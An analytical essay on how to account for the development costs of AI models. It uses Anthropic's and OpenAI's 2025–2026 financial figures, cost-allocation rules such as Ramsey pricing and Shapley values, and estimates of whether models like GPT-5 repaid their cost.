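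Epoch AI cites a projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025. If final training runs took the same share of that as in 2024, they cost about $860 million, or 2.5% of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025. Dividing OpenAI's total spending by the number of models it released would therefore greatly overstate the cost per model.

Net losses are even less useful for this purpose. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, not spending on chips or researchers. Investors had lent the company money that converts into shares, and accounting rules counted the rise in the shares' value as a loss.

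Even a company's computing costs can rise for reasons largely unrelated to how much computing it uses. Anthropic's third-quarter figure includes $5 billion for capacity under short-term contracts, which the company said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. This rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, largely because of those contracts.

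### What the 85% margin measures

Anthropic kept about 8 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and lost about 3 cents per dollar in the third. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* could easily give the impression that the company keeps 85 cents.

The 85% is almost certainly Anthropic's gross margin on inference, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for customers. This margin leaves out the cost of developing models. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI, discussed an 85% inference margin in its analysis of Anthropic's prospectus.

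Other figures from the prospectus support this reading. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went on research and development, and that the company estimated less than a third served customers. If serving customers cost 15% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue, that was $2.4 billion, or 27% of the computing bill.

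| First half of 2026 | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|
| After computing that served customers | 85% |
| After all computing | 45% |
| After all operating costs | −4% |

SemiAnalysis also gives a "compute margin" of 41%, which probably corresponds to the middle row. The same calculation gives 42% for the third quarter.

An inference margin of 85% would be much higher than Anthropic's gross margin in 2025, which was reportedly about 40%. SemiAnalysis found that revenue per megawatt of inference capacity had risen from about $16 million to more than $60 million. If each megawatt costs the same to run as before, the cost of serving customers falls from 60 cents per dollar of revenue to 16 cents, which is enough to explain the higher margin.

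On this measure, $100 of Claude usage cost Anthropic about $15 in computing. The full cost of the sale may be higher, because more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic doesn't reveal what it pays those companies.

### Why the accounts don't give the cost of one model

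A company can use the same chips to serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. To split the cost of the chips, it has to decide which activity to charge for the hours when they were idle or held ready for a surge in demand. Anthropic's figure for the cost of serving customers is therefore an estimate, and a different rule could move billions of dollars between serving customers and running experiments.

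Several models share the same R&D spending, so even an exact total would not show what one model cost to develop. Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on R&D computing in the first half of 2026, above Epoch AI's estimate of $4.1 billion for all of 2025. That money paid for work on several sizes of Claude, for versions still in development, and for experiments whose results all of them could use.

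A company can spread the cost of a factory over the years it uses the building, but accounting rules generally require it to record research as an expense as soon as the work happens. If an AI company spends $1 billion a quarter for a year developing a model, then sells it for a year, its accounts show $4 billion of development cost before the first sale and none during the year of sales.

When a company develops models continuously, it reports revenue from one model in the same quarter as the costs of developing another. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released after April. Much of the cost of developing those models would have appeared in earlier quarters, while the third quarter's research expense was largely for models that customers couldn't buy yet.

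The timing of these expenses also depends on how a developer gets its chips. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing capacity from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and that it spreads those costs over time. Its quarterly expenses could therefore change even if its researchers ran the same experiments.

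The accounts still give a rough upper limit on the computing cost of a model. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is right, a model that Anthropic developed entirely within that year can't have used more than $4.1 billion of computing. If final runs made up a tenth of that spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, all of Anthropic's final runs that year cost about $400 million together.

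## Dividing development costs among users and over time

A builder can spread the development cost of a model over everything the model goes on to do, a practice known as amortisation. The basic formula is:

charge per unit = development cost / units served over the model's life

A hypothetical model costs $5 billion to develop, including experiments, and stays on sale for one year. Its development cost works out to $5 per million tokens if it processes one quadrillion tokens (a million billion) in that year, and $1 per million if it processes five quadrillion. For an engineer who uses 1.2 billion tokens a year, or about three of the hypothetical 30-round sessions per working day, the share is $6,000 at the lower volume and $1,200 at the higher one. The share falls because other people use the model more, while the engineer's own work stays the same.

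A per-user charge for development is an accounting figure, and customers may not pay enough to cover it. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, the engineer's 1.2 billion tokens cost about $1,340. If everyone used the same mix of tokens at those prices, one quadrillion tokens would bring in $1.1 billion, far less than the model cost. Five quadrillion would bring in $5.6 billion, revenue that would also have to cover inference.

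### Cost, lifetime and unit

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from five quadrillion tokens a year.

| Assumption | Charge per million tokens | Engineer's share per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, sold for one year | $1 | $1,200 |
| One quadrillion tokens instead of five | $5 | $6,000 |
| Sold for four months instead of a year | $3 | $3,600 |
| Only the final training run counts | $0.10 | $120 |

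The third row assumes that the builder replaces the model every four months with another $5 billion model. The last row assumes that the final training run made up a tenth of the cost, close to the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to final training runs in 2024.

The choice of unit matters as much. Suppose 4 million engineers use 4.8 quadrillion of the tokens through coding agents, and 96 million other people use the remaining 0.2 quadrillion in chat. The engineers run 3.2 billion sessions a year, and the chat customers have 21.8 billion conversations. Each group pays the builder $5 billion.

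| Divide by | Charge | Coding customers' share | Chat customers' share | Each engineer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $1 per million | $4.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $1,200 |
| Revenue | 50 cents per dollar | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $625 |
| Tasks | 20 cents per task | $0.64 billion | $4.36 billion | $160 |
| Users | $50 per user | $0.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $50 |

Dividing development costs by tokens assigns most of them to coding customers, because coding agents repeatedly reread their own history. A cached input token on Fable 5.2 costs a two-hundredth as much as an output token, but this method assigns both the same share. Dividing by tasks assigns the same share to a question about a recipe as to a 30-round software repair. Dividing by users suits a business that sells subscriptions better than one that sells tokens, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue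 surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token consumption.

Dividing development costs in proportion to revenue avoids these problems, because a customer who pays twice as much is assigned twice the share. But the builder can't use these shares to set its prices, because the shares depend on the prices.

### How the charge and the price affect each other

The development charge per token depends on usage, usage depends on the price, and the builder may want a price that recovers the charge. Suppose customers would use five quadrillion tokens if the builder added $1 per million to its serving costs, and one quadrillion if it added $5. Either markup would recover $5 billion, so the builder can't use the development cost to choose between them.

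If customers are more sensitive to price, recalculating the charge after each price change can keep pushing it up. Suppose the builder adds $5 per million tokens and customers use only half a quadrillion tokens. It recovers $2.5 billion, half the cost, and the formula now gives a charge of $10 per million. If the builder raises its price to match, more customers leave and the charge goes up again.

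Rivals' prices usually limit what a builder can charge, whatever its models cost to develop. Nolan reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by about $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more.

Builders also take a risk by buying computing capacity in advance. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no matching commitment. If demand falls short, the company has to spread those costs over fewer tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer its spending plans were relatively cautious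 because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

### Three rules for sharing a cost

The builder would have needed the same training run with half as many customers, so no part of its cost can be traced to a particular engineer. Any set of shares that adds up to $5 billion would cover the full cost. The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas argued in *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) that most divisions of a shared cost are arbitrary because no observation could show which division is correct.

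Economists have instead proposed rules that serve particular purposes. The simplest is to charge users in proportion to their use, and regulators long applied versions of this rule to railways and telephone companies. Ronald Braeutigam's *An Analysis of Fully Distributed Cost Pricing in Regulated Industries* (1980) examined versions that divide shared costs in proportion to each service's output, revenue or directly attributable costs. All are easy to calculate, but they leave out how customers respond to the resulting prices.

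Ramsey pricing starts from that response. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (1927), Frank Ramsey asked how a government could raise a fixed sum from taxes on goods with the least harm to consumers. Marcel Boiteux applied the same mathematics in 1956 to public enterprises that have to cover their costs. When demand for each product doesn't depend on the prices of the others, the rule is:

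(price − marginal cost) / price = *k* / elasticity

The seller sets *k* just high enough to cover its fixed costs. Elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, so buyers who would hardly cut back pay a higher markup.

Suppose coding customers have an elasticity of 1, chat customers have an elasticity of 2, and each group spends $5 billion at the final prices. Then *k* has to be two-thirds. The markup is two-thirds of the coding price and one-third of the chat price, so coding customers contribute $3.33 billion and chat customers $1.67 billion.

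Of all the divisions that cover the cost, this one loses the least usage, measured by its value to customers. It may still be unfair, since coding customers might be insensitive to price only because they have built their work around one model and can't easily leave. The builder also needs to know how sensitive each group of customers is to price, which changes whenever a rival releases something better.

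Lloyd Shapley's *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) gives a third rule, based on what each customer adds to the cost. If customers joined one at a time and each paid the cost they added, the first would pay the most. The rule therefore averages each customer's payment over every possible order of joining.

One way to divide a model's development cost among groups of users requires the builder to estimate what it would have spent for each group alone. Suppose a model for coding alone would have cost $4 billion and one for chat alone $3 billion. One model for both costs $5 billion because the two uses share much of the training.

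| Order of joining | Coding pays | Chat pays |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, then chat | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Chat, then coding | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Average (Shapley value) | $3 billion | $2 billion |

Each engineer's share is now $750, compared with $833 under Ramsey pricing and $1,200 in proportion to tokens.

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a cost among customers meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, customers who always add the same cost must pay the same, and a customer who adds no cost must pay nothing. If there are two separate costs, each customer's share of the combined cost must also equal the sum of their shares of each. Someone who rejects any of these conditions could choose a different rule.

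The split also depends on who counts as a customer. If the builder divides the engineers into professionals and hobbyists, and each group alone would still need the $4 billion model, the Shapley value assigns each group $1.67 billion of the cost. Together they pay $3.33 billion instead of $3 billion, although the model and its use have not changed.

The costs in the table are still enough to rule out some divisions. Gerald Faulhaber proposed in *Cross-Subsidization* (1975) that no group should pay more than it would cost to serve that group alone, or less than it adds to the cost of serving the others. By this test, coding customers should pay between $2 billion and $4 billion. Dividing by tokens fails because coding customers would pay $4.8 billion, more than the $4 billion cost of their own model. Dividing by users or tasks fails because chat customers would pay more than the $3 billion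 their own model would cost. The revenue, Ramsey and Shapley divisions all pass, but the test allows an engineer's share to be anywhere from $500 to $1,000.

In practice, the weak point is estimating what models that were never built would have cost. A builder might be able to estimate what it spent on coding data and experiments, but outsiders can't, so a published "development cost per engineer" is almost always based on tokens, revenue or users.

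### How long a model earns

The formula also depends on the model's lifetime, which the builder knows only once it has ended. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for 127 days, from August 7, 2025 until the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. In an analyst note, the investment research firm PitchBook puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months, but says the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer.

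A model can keep bringing in revenue after newer models surpass it. Anthropic still lists prices for Opus 4.1, which several newer versions have replaced. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that OpenAI's overall margin rose in 2025 partly because customers moved toward cheaper older models. A calculation that assumes a model's life ends when its successor is released would leave out this income.

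Even if the model's lifetime is known, the builder has to decide how to spread the cost over it. Equal monthly charges for the invented model would be $417 million. But if usage halves every six months, a token in the twelfth month is charged about 3.6 times as much as one in the first. Charging every token the same amount avoids this, but the builder has to forecast total usage on the first day.

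A model can also lose value because it becomes cheaper to reproduce. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4.5, which it says took about $200 million for initial training and $2 million for refinement. With better refinement methods that emerged around September 2024, the same performance could be reached with about $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of refinement. Dividing the original cost would therefore give a charge about nine times as high as dividing the replacement cost. The builder has to recover the original cost to get its money back, while a new competitor would have to recover something closer to the replacement cost.

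### Each model as a company

Amodei argued on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that calendar-year accounts make an AI company's business look less healthy than it is because they set revenue from current models against spending on future ones. In Amodei's example, a company trains a $100 million model in 2023 that brings in $200 million in 2024. Each later model costs ten times as much as the one before and brings in twice its cost the following year.

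| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year. But if each model were a separate company, the 2023 model would have made a profit of $100 million and the 2024 model a profit of $1 billion. Amodei compared the pattern to starting a new and much more expensive company each year while the last one is still bringing in money.

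Amodei called the example "cartoonish" and set aside the cost of running the models, but whether a model is profitable depends on that cost. A model that brings in twice what it cost to develop makes a profit only if more than half of the revenue is left after paying for inference. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was reportedly about 40%. At that margin, the 2023 model would have brought in $80 million after running costs and lost $20 million overall. At the 85% inference margin suggested by Anthropic's prospectus, it would have brought in $170 million after running costs and made a $70 million profit.

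When Collison suggested that models might earn back their cost in nine to 12 months, Amodei declined to make specific claims and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model. The Decoder quotes him as saying more directly elsewhere, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year."

Even if every past model was profitable, the company as a whole might not be. In Amodei's example, the first two models earned a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the third costs $10 billion and brings in only $5 billion, its loss is more than four times that profit. Amodei acknowledged that if models stop improving, there could be a one-time loss on a very expensive one.

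The analogy with separate companies is also limited, because a model builder that stops developing new models may soon lose its customers, whereas a company that stops opening new factories can keep selling what its old ones make. Dubach makes this objection in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, arguing that open-source alternatives would catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. In that case, part of the spending on the next model is needed just to keep existing revenue, and leaving it out makes the current model look too profitable. The rest is an investment in growth, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the two.

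### Whether GPT-5 repaid its cost

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests Amodei's idea on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so the paper uses all of the company's revenue from the 127 days when GPT-5 was its leading model, including revenue from older models such as GPT-4o.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference | $4 billion |
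| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff who weren't doing research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |

The gross margin was about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After the other costs, OpenAI roughly broke even. Counting a revenue-sharing deal that reportedly gives Microsoft about 20% of sales would turn that into a loss. These figures exclude research and development costs.

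Sevilla and colleagues compared GPT-5's gross profit with OpenAI's spending on research and development between the release of o3 in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5 that August. They estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, about $5 billion of it in those four months. GPT-5's gross profit of $2 billion covered less than half of that $5 billion.

The $5 billion figure seems slightly too high on the study's own assumptions. The study assigns 35% of the year's spending to the period between April 16 and August 7. If spending grows 2.3-fold a year, as the study assumes, that period accounts for about 29%, or $4.3 billion, and GPT-5 still falls well short of this lower amount.

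The shortfall depends more on which research counts. Sevilla and colleagues left out earlier reasoning models such as o1, whose development probably helped GPT-5, and most of the work on GPT-5.1, though they included its revenue. But they charged GPT-5 for all of OpenAI's research in those months, some of which will help later models. They say there is no "conceptually clean way" to assign the spending to one model. Counting only final training runs would reverse the result. If those runs used the same share of research computing as in 2024, they would have cost less than $300 million, which GPT-5 earned back within its first month.

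Serving free users also accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Without that cost, GPT-5's gross profit would have been closer to $4 billion, near the lower estimate of its development cost. But ChatGPT attracts paying users through its free service, so OpenAI would have lost some revenue by dropping free users.

GPT-5 would also have recovered more of its development cost if it had led OpenAI's range for longer than four months. At $500 million of gross profit a month, it needed nine or ten months to recover the full cost. Sevilla and colleagues extended the calculation to GPT-5.2, which used the same line of research. By early March 2026, the models together had earned about $4 billion in gross profit and had cost more than $7 billion to develop.

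Amodei's example and the GPT-5 estimate both compare a model's revenue with earlier spending, but doing so improves the result much more in Amodei's example. Costs in that example grow tenfold with each model, so using the previous year's spending makes the cost ten times smaller. OpenAI's research spending grew 2.3-fold a year, and the gap between developing GPT-5 and selling it was only about four months. On the same assumptions, OpenAI spent about $6.3 billion on research while GPT-5 was on sale. Counting the earlier research spending of $4.3 billion instead reduces the shortfall from $4.3 billion to $2.3 billion. If spending stopped growing, matching revenue to earlier spending would make no difference.

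The other large difference is the margin. If OpenAI had kept 85% of GPT-5's revenue after inference instead of 30%, it would have had $5.1 billion, about enough to cover even the higher cost estimate. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the claim that every model is profitable, at least when the cost includes all research, but this result may not apply to models with much higher margins.

Anthropic's 2026 figures are more favorable to Amodei. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. If inference cost 15% of revenue, $13.8 billion remained for other expenses. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in all of 2025. The next table compares the calendar accounts with accounts that charge the 2025 research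 computing instead.

| First half of 2026 | Calendar accounts | Matched accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after inference | $13.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Research computing | $6.5 billion (2026) | $4.1 billion (2025) |
| All other operating costs | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Result | −$0.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

The matched column charges a full year of research computing to half a year of sales, which makes the result look worse than it should. But some models sold in the spring were presumably still in development in early 2026, and the $8.0 billion includes the pay of researchers working on future models. The table is too rough to show the profit on any one Claude model, but it shows that Anthropic can plausibly make money on its models while reporting a loss.

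Much of the improvement comes from growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its computing costs were less than four times as high. Growth has since slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments. The models it develops with this computing capacity will need far more revenue to repay their cost than the current ones did.

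### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained settings, known as weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. A hosting company can download one, run it on rented chips and sell access by the token. The company pays nothing towards the model's development unless the licence requires a fee.

Suppose the hypothetical $5 billion model is open-weight and costs 20 cents per million tokens to run. Another company can host it, charge 25 cents and make a profit. The developer would have to charge $1.20 to cover running costs and recover the $5 billion over five quadrillion tokens, but few customers would pay that when they can get the same model elsewhere for 25 cents. If other hosts served four-fifths of those tokens, the developer would have to recover the $5 billion from the remaining fifth. This would add $5 per million tokens to its price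 instead of $1, which would drive away more customers.

Competition between hosts therefore pushes the price toward the cost of inference, so an engineer who uses the model pays almost none of the $5 billion development cost, which somebody else has already paid. A firm that runs the model on its own computers pays for hardware, electricity and maintenance staff, but not for development.

Developers can recover some of the development cost in other ways. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists five sources of income for Chinese AI companies, many of which publish their weights: consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirect income from cloud computing and advertising. A cloud company might give away a model because customers will rent the company's servers to run it. In that case, the price of computing includes some of the development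 cost, but token prices don't show it.

So far this income has been small. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. MiniMax and Z.ai, which both release open-weight models, spent several times their revenue on research and development alone in the parts of 2025 that their Hong Kong listing documents cover, so investors paid for most of the development. If investors become less willing to pay, users could face higher prices or stop getting new models.

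Competition from open-weight models can also raise the development charge per token for models whose weights stay private. When a free alternative becomes good enough for routine coding, a builder like Anthropic has to cut its price or lose that work, and it has less time to recover its model's cost. PitchBook says that open-weight models have narrowed the gap on benchmarks but can't match Anthropic's place in business customers' existing systems. If the invented model lost half its expected usage to such a rival, the development charge on its remaining tokens would double to $2 per million, though the builder might have to lower its price to keep the remaining usage.

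## Whether training costs belong in the comparison

A firm choosing between an agent and an engineer doesn't need to divide up the model's development cost, because it pays the token price regardless of what the model cost to develop or who paid for it. Development costs do belong in other decisions that can still change them.

| Decision | Cost of developing the current model | Cost of developing the next model |
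|---|---|---|
| A firm buys AI usage or hires an engineer | Leave out | Leave out, but allow for price changes |
| A builder sets the price of a model | Leave out | Leave out |
| An investor considers funding the next model | Leave out | Count in full |
| A society considers putting more resources into AI | Leave out | Count in full, once |

### Counting training twice

Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a year to use a model, and a quarter of the builder's revenue goes to repay development. The firm's bill already includes $5,000 of development cost. Adding another $5,000 for training counts that cost twice and gives a total of $25,000, which is more than the firm pays. If the agent saves $23,000 of engineering time, the firm gains $3,000, but the double count shows a $2,000 loss.

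The price may recover only part of the development cost. If the firm's share of that cost is $8,000 and the price recovers $5,000 of it, investors bear the other $3,000. The full cost of the usage is then $23,000, but the firm still pays $20,000. Firms likewise don't add the cost of designing a processor to the price of an engineer's laptop.

More than a quarter of a customer's bill can be at risk of double counting. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, or 40% of its revenue. Kahn puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds Anthropic's total computing costs for the period, so it probably includes other research costs such as pay. On these figures, a customer with a $20,000 bill was already paying for $8,000 to $12,000 of research, much of it for later models.

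### Builders, investors and society

As the previous section showed, a builder can't work out what to charge from a model's development cost. The best price is the one that leaves the most money after serving costs. Suppose the $5 billion model from that section costs 20 cents per million tokens to run, and demand varies with price as follows.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | Left after serving costs |
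|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | 5 quadrillion | $5 billion |
| $2.20 | 3 quadrillion | $6 billion |
| $5.20 | 1 quadrillion | $5 billion |

The best of these prices is $2.20, which gives the builder a profit of $1 billion. If the model had cost $8 billion to develop, the builder would lose $2 billion at that price and $3 billion at either of the others. The development cost determines whether the model was a good investment, but it doesn't change which price is best.

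The next model is different because the builder and its investors can still decide not to develop it. Suppose it would cost $6 billion to develop and bring in $9 billion after serving costs. If the current model would otherwise keep earning $4 billion, the new one adds only $5 billion, which is less than it costs to develop. But if a rival's release is about to cut the current model's earnings to $1 billion, the new one adds $8 billion and is worth building.

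The answer can also change partway through. Once the builder has spent $3 billion on the new model, finishing it costs only $3 billion more. Finishing is then worthwhile even if the model adds just $5 billion, although that would not have justified spending the full $6 billion.

A society should count the resources that future models will need, but adding customers' token bills would count some of those resources twice, because the bills help pay for the same chips and researchers. The cost of training existing models matters only for judging whether AI has been worth the expense so far.

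One firm's purchases have almost no effect on whether an AI company trains another model. A $20,000 bill, for example, is less than a three-millionth of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. But the combined purchases of all its customers do affect whether it trains another model, so a government deciding whether to tax or subsidise the industry should count training costs, even though no single customer needs to.

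### Why a buyer might still worry about training

A firm that dismisses engineers because of the price of AI needs months to reverse that decision, but its supplier can change the price much faster. If customers pay less than the full cost of AI, investors pay the rest, and those investors may stop. Landymore writes that tokens could now be the cheapest they will ever be because model companies are subsidising them to win customers.

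In *AI's Brokenomics*, the writer Ed Zitron argues that most users would refuse to pay what AI actually costs. He also argues that model builders could not become profitable by giving up training, because their models would eventually fall into obscurity. He therefore considers training "a cost of goods sold, and not a capital expenditure".

Training costs are not strictly part of the cost of goods sold, because they don't rise with each sale. But Zitron is right that a model builder has to keep paying for training to stay competitive, so its revenue must eventually cover that cost if investors won't. OpenAI sought $30 billion in its latest fundraising and raised $11 billion, which Zitron takes in *Running Dry* (2026) as a sign that investors are running out of patience.

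Some customers have already lost a subsidy, because GitHub moved its Copilot plans to usage-based billing on June 1, 2026. GitHub said it had been absorbing much of the rising cost of inference and that this was "no longer sustainable", according to Zitron in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*. As early as 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Copilot was losing more than $20 a month on the average user, who paid $10.

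GitHub attributed the change to the cost of long agent sessions rather than training, so a customer who had tried to predict it by dividing up training costs would have used the wrong expense.

An increase in token prices matters more to a firm with a larger token bill. Suppose a firm dismisses an engineer who costs $201,700 a year and replaces the work with $60,000 of tokens and $90,000 of extra review by colleagues. It saves $51,700, but an 86% increase in token prices would eliminate that saving. If the firm needed only $10,000 of tokens and the same amount of review, token prices could rise elevenfold before the replacement cost more than the engineer.

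### Testing the subsidy claim

A rough test is to compare a builder's total operating costs with its revenue. If costs are higher, something other than current sales has to cover the difference. The table uses figures from audited documents, reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and quarterly results from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The last column assumes that customers would buy the same amount at the higher price.

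| Company and period | Costs as a multiple of revenue | Price increase needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.4 | 237% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 2.6 | 160% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 2.35 | 135% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 1.35 | 35% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 0.92 | None |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 1.03 | 3% |

OpenAI's third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion is an adjusted figure that excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The table adds that pay to the loss, which makes the ratio more comparable with the one for 2025.

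Anthropic's customers came close to covering all of its costs in the third quarter, including research on models that weren't yet on sale. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs. The claim that investors pay for most of the AI that firms use is therefore plausible for OpenAI but wrong for Anthropic.

Anthropic's cash figures give similar results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and notes that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It has therefore used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money, and it has taken in more than $20 billion of revenue since the start of 2025. Cash figures leave out some real costs, such as pay in shares, but these are hard to reconcile with a large subsidy for the average Anthropic customer.

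Some estimates of the subsidy are much larger. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that they typically put a builder's costs at $8 to $14 per dollar of revenue. That can't be true of OpenAI as a whole, because even at $8 its costs in 2025 would have been about $105 billion instead of $34 billion.

Figures like these probably come from the heaviest subscribers. Zitron cites a test in which SemiAnalysis used subscriptions up to their limits. A $200-a-month plan provided $8,000 of tokens at Anthropic's list prices, or $14,000 at OpenAI's. But list prices are much higher than serving costs. At the 85% inference margin suggested by Anthropic's prospectus, serving $8,000 of tokens would cost $1,200.

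That is still six times the subscription fee, so a customer who uses the whole allowance gets a large subsidy. Anthropic would cover its serving costs on the plan if the customer used less than about $1,330 of tokens a month, a sixth of the limit. SemiAnalysis assumed a margin of 75%, which would lower that threshold to $800. The test doesn't show how much a typical subscriber uses.

### What the ratios can't show

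Research on future models can push an AI company's costs above its revenue even when customers pay the full cost of what they use. In Amodei's simplified example, the company spent five times its revenue in 2024, although the model it was selling earned twice what it had cost to develop.

Research also explains most of OpenAI's high ratio for 2025. Of its $34 billion in costs, $19.2 billion was for research and development, and $7.5 billion was for what it classed as the cost of revenue. Without research, its costs would have been 1.13 times its revenue. OpenAI's customers paid more than the cost of revenue, but not enough to cover all of its sales, marketing and administration as well.

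A company-wide ratio also combines customers who pay very different amounts for what they use. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users in June, and most of OpenAI's free users bring in little or no revenue. A business that pays list price for every token might cover its full share of costs while OpenAI as a whole loses money.

According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid by usage. SemiAnalysis tested subscription plans, which therefore brought in only a minority of the revenue. A firm that pays by usage can learn little about its own price from the losses on a $200 subscription.

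Unusual charges distort the ratios too. Anthropic's third-quarter costs include a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, costs would have been 92% of revenue, the same as in the second quarter. Costs also include the $5 billion of short-term computing. If long-term rates were 30% lower, buying that computing on long-term contracts would have saved a further $1.5 billion.

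Net losses would be a worse basis for the test. OpenAI's 2025 net loss of $60.35 billion includes a $41.6 billion charge like the one that inflated Anthropic's loss. Using OpenAI's net loss would raise the ratio from 2.6 to 5.6.

Supplier discounts also make the builders' finances look better than they are. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing at below-market rates. Zitron writes that Anthropic negotiated a discount for the first two months of its computing deal with SpaceX, which would have helped its second-quarter profit. A supplier that gives such discounts is paying part of the builder's costs, and it may later want the full rate.

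The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Suppose a builder makes $100 of sales, pays a partner $20 and has $100 of other costs. Its ratio of costs to revenue is 1.2 if it records the full $100 as revenue and 1.25 if it records only its $80 share, so this difference matters much less than research spending.

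The right test would compare the price of a million tokens with the cost of producing them. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't include the number of tokens the company processed, or its revenue or cost per token. They note that US regulators already require oil producers to report the equivalent figures for a barrel of oil, and want AI companies to do the same.

Past accounts may also be a poor guide to the future. Zitron argues in *Exit Liquidity* (2026) that Anthropic's commitments have made it a completely different company from the one that earned a profit in the second quarter. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion on its computing and infrastructure agreements by the end of September 2027. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it has to keep growing to cover these payments and its other costs.

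That is a good reason for investors to be cautious, but it doesn't mean prices will rise. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. An airline with empty seats usually cuts fares, because another passenger costs it very little, and a builder with idle servers has the same incentive.

### Whether prices would rise

Zitron doubts that builders can raise prices, because their customers are already resisting current ones. If that is right, the danger to a firm that depends on AI is that its supplier fails, rather than that its bill steadily rises. Even then, a buyer could run the supplier's models at a profit as long as customers paid more than the cost of inference. The buyer wouldn't need to recover the original training cost, but it might not fund the development of better models.

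Competition has mostly pushed prices down so far. Dina reports that OpenAI cut prices aggressively in the third quarter. Its revenue grew by almost 50%, and its costs fell relative to revenue, but its adjusted loss still widened by $800 million. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to reduce its token prices. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) lists "tumbling token prices" as a threat to the company.

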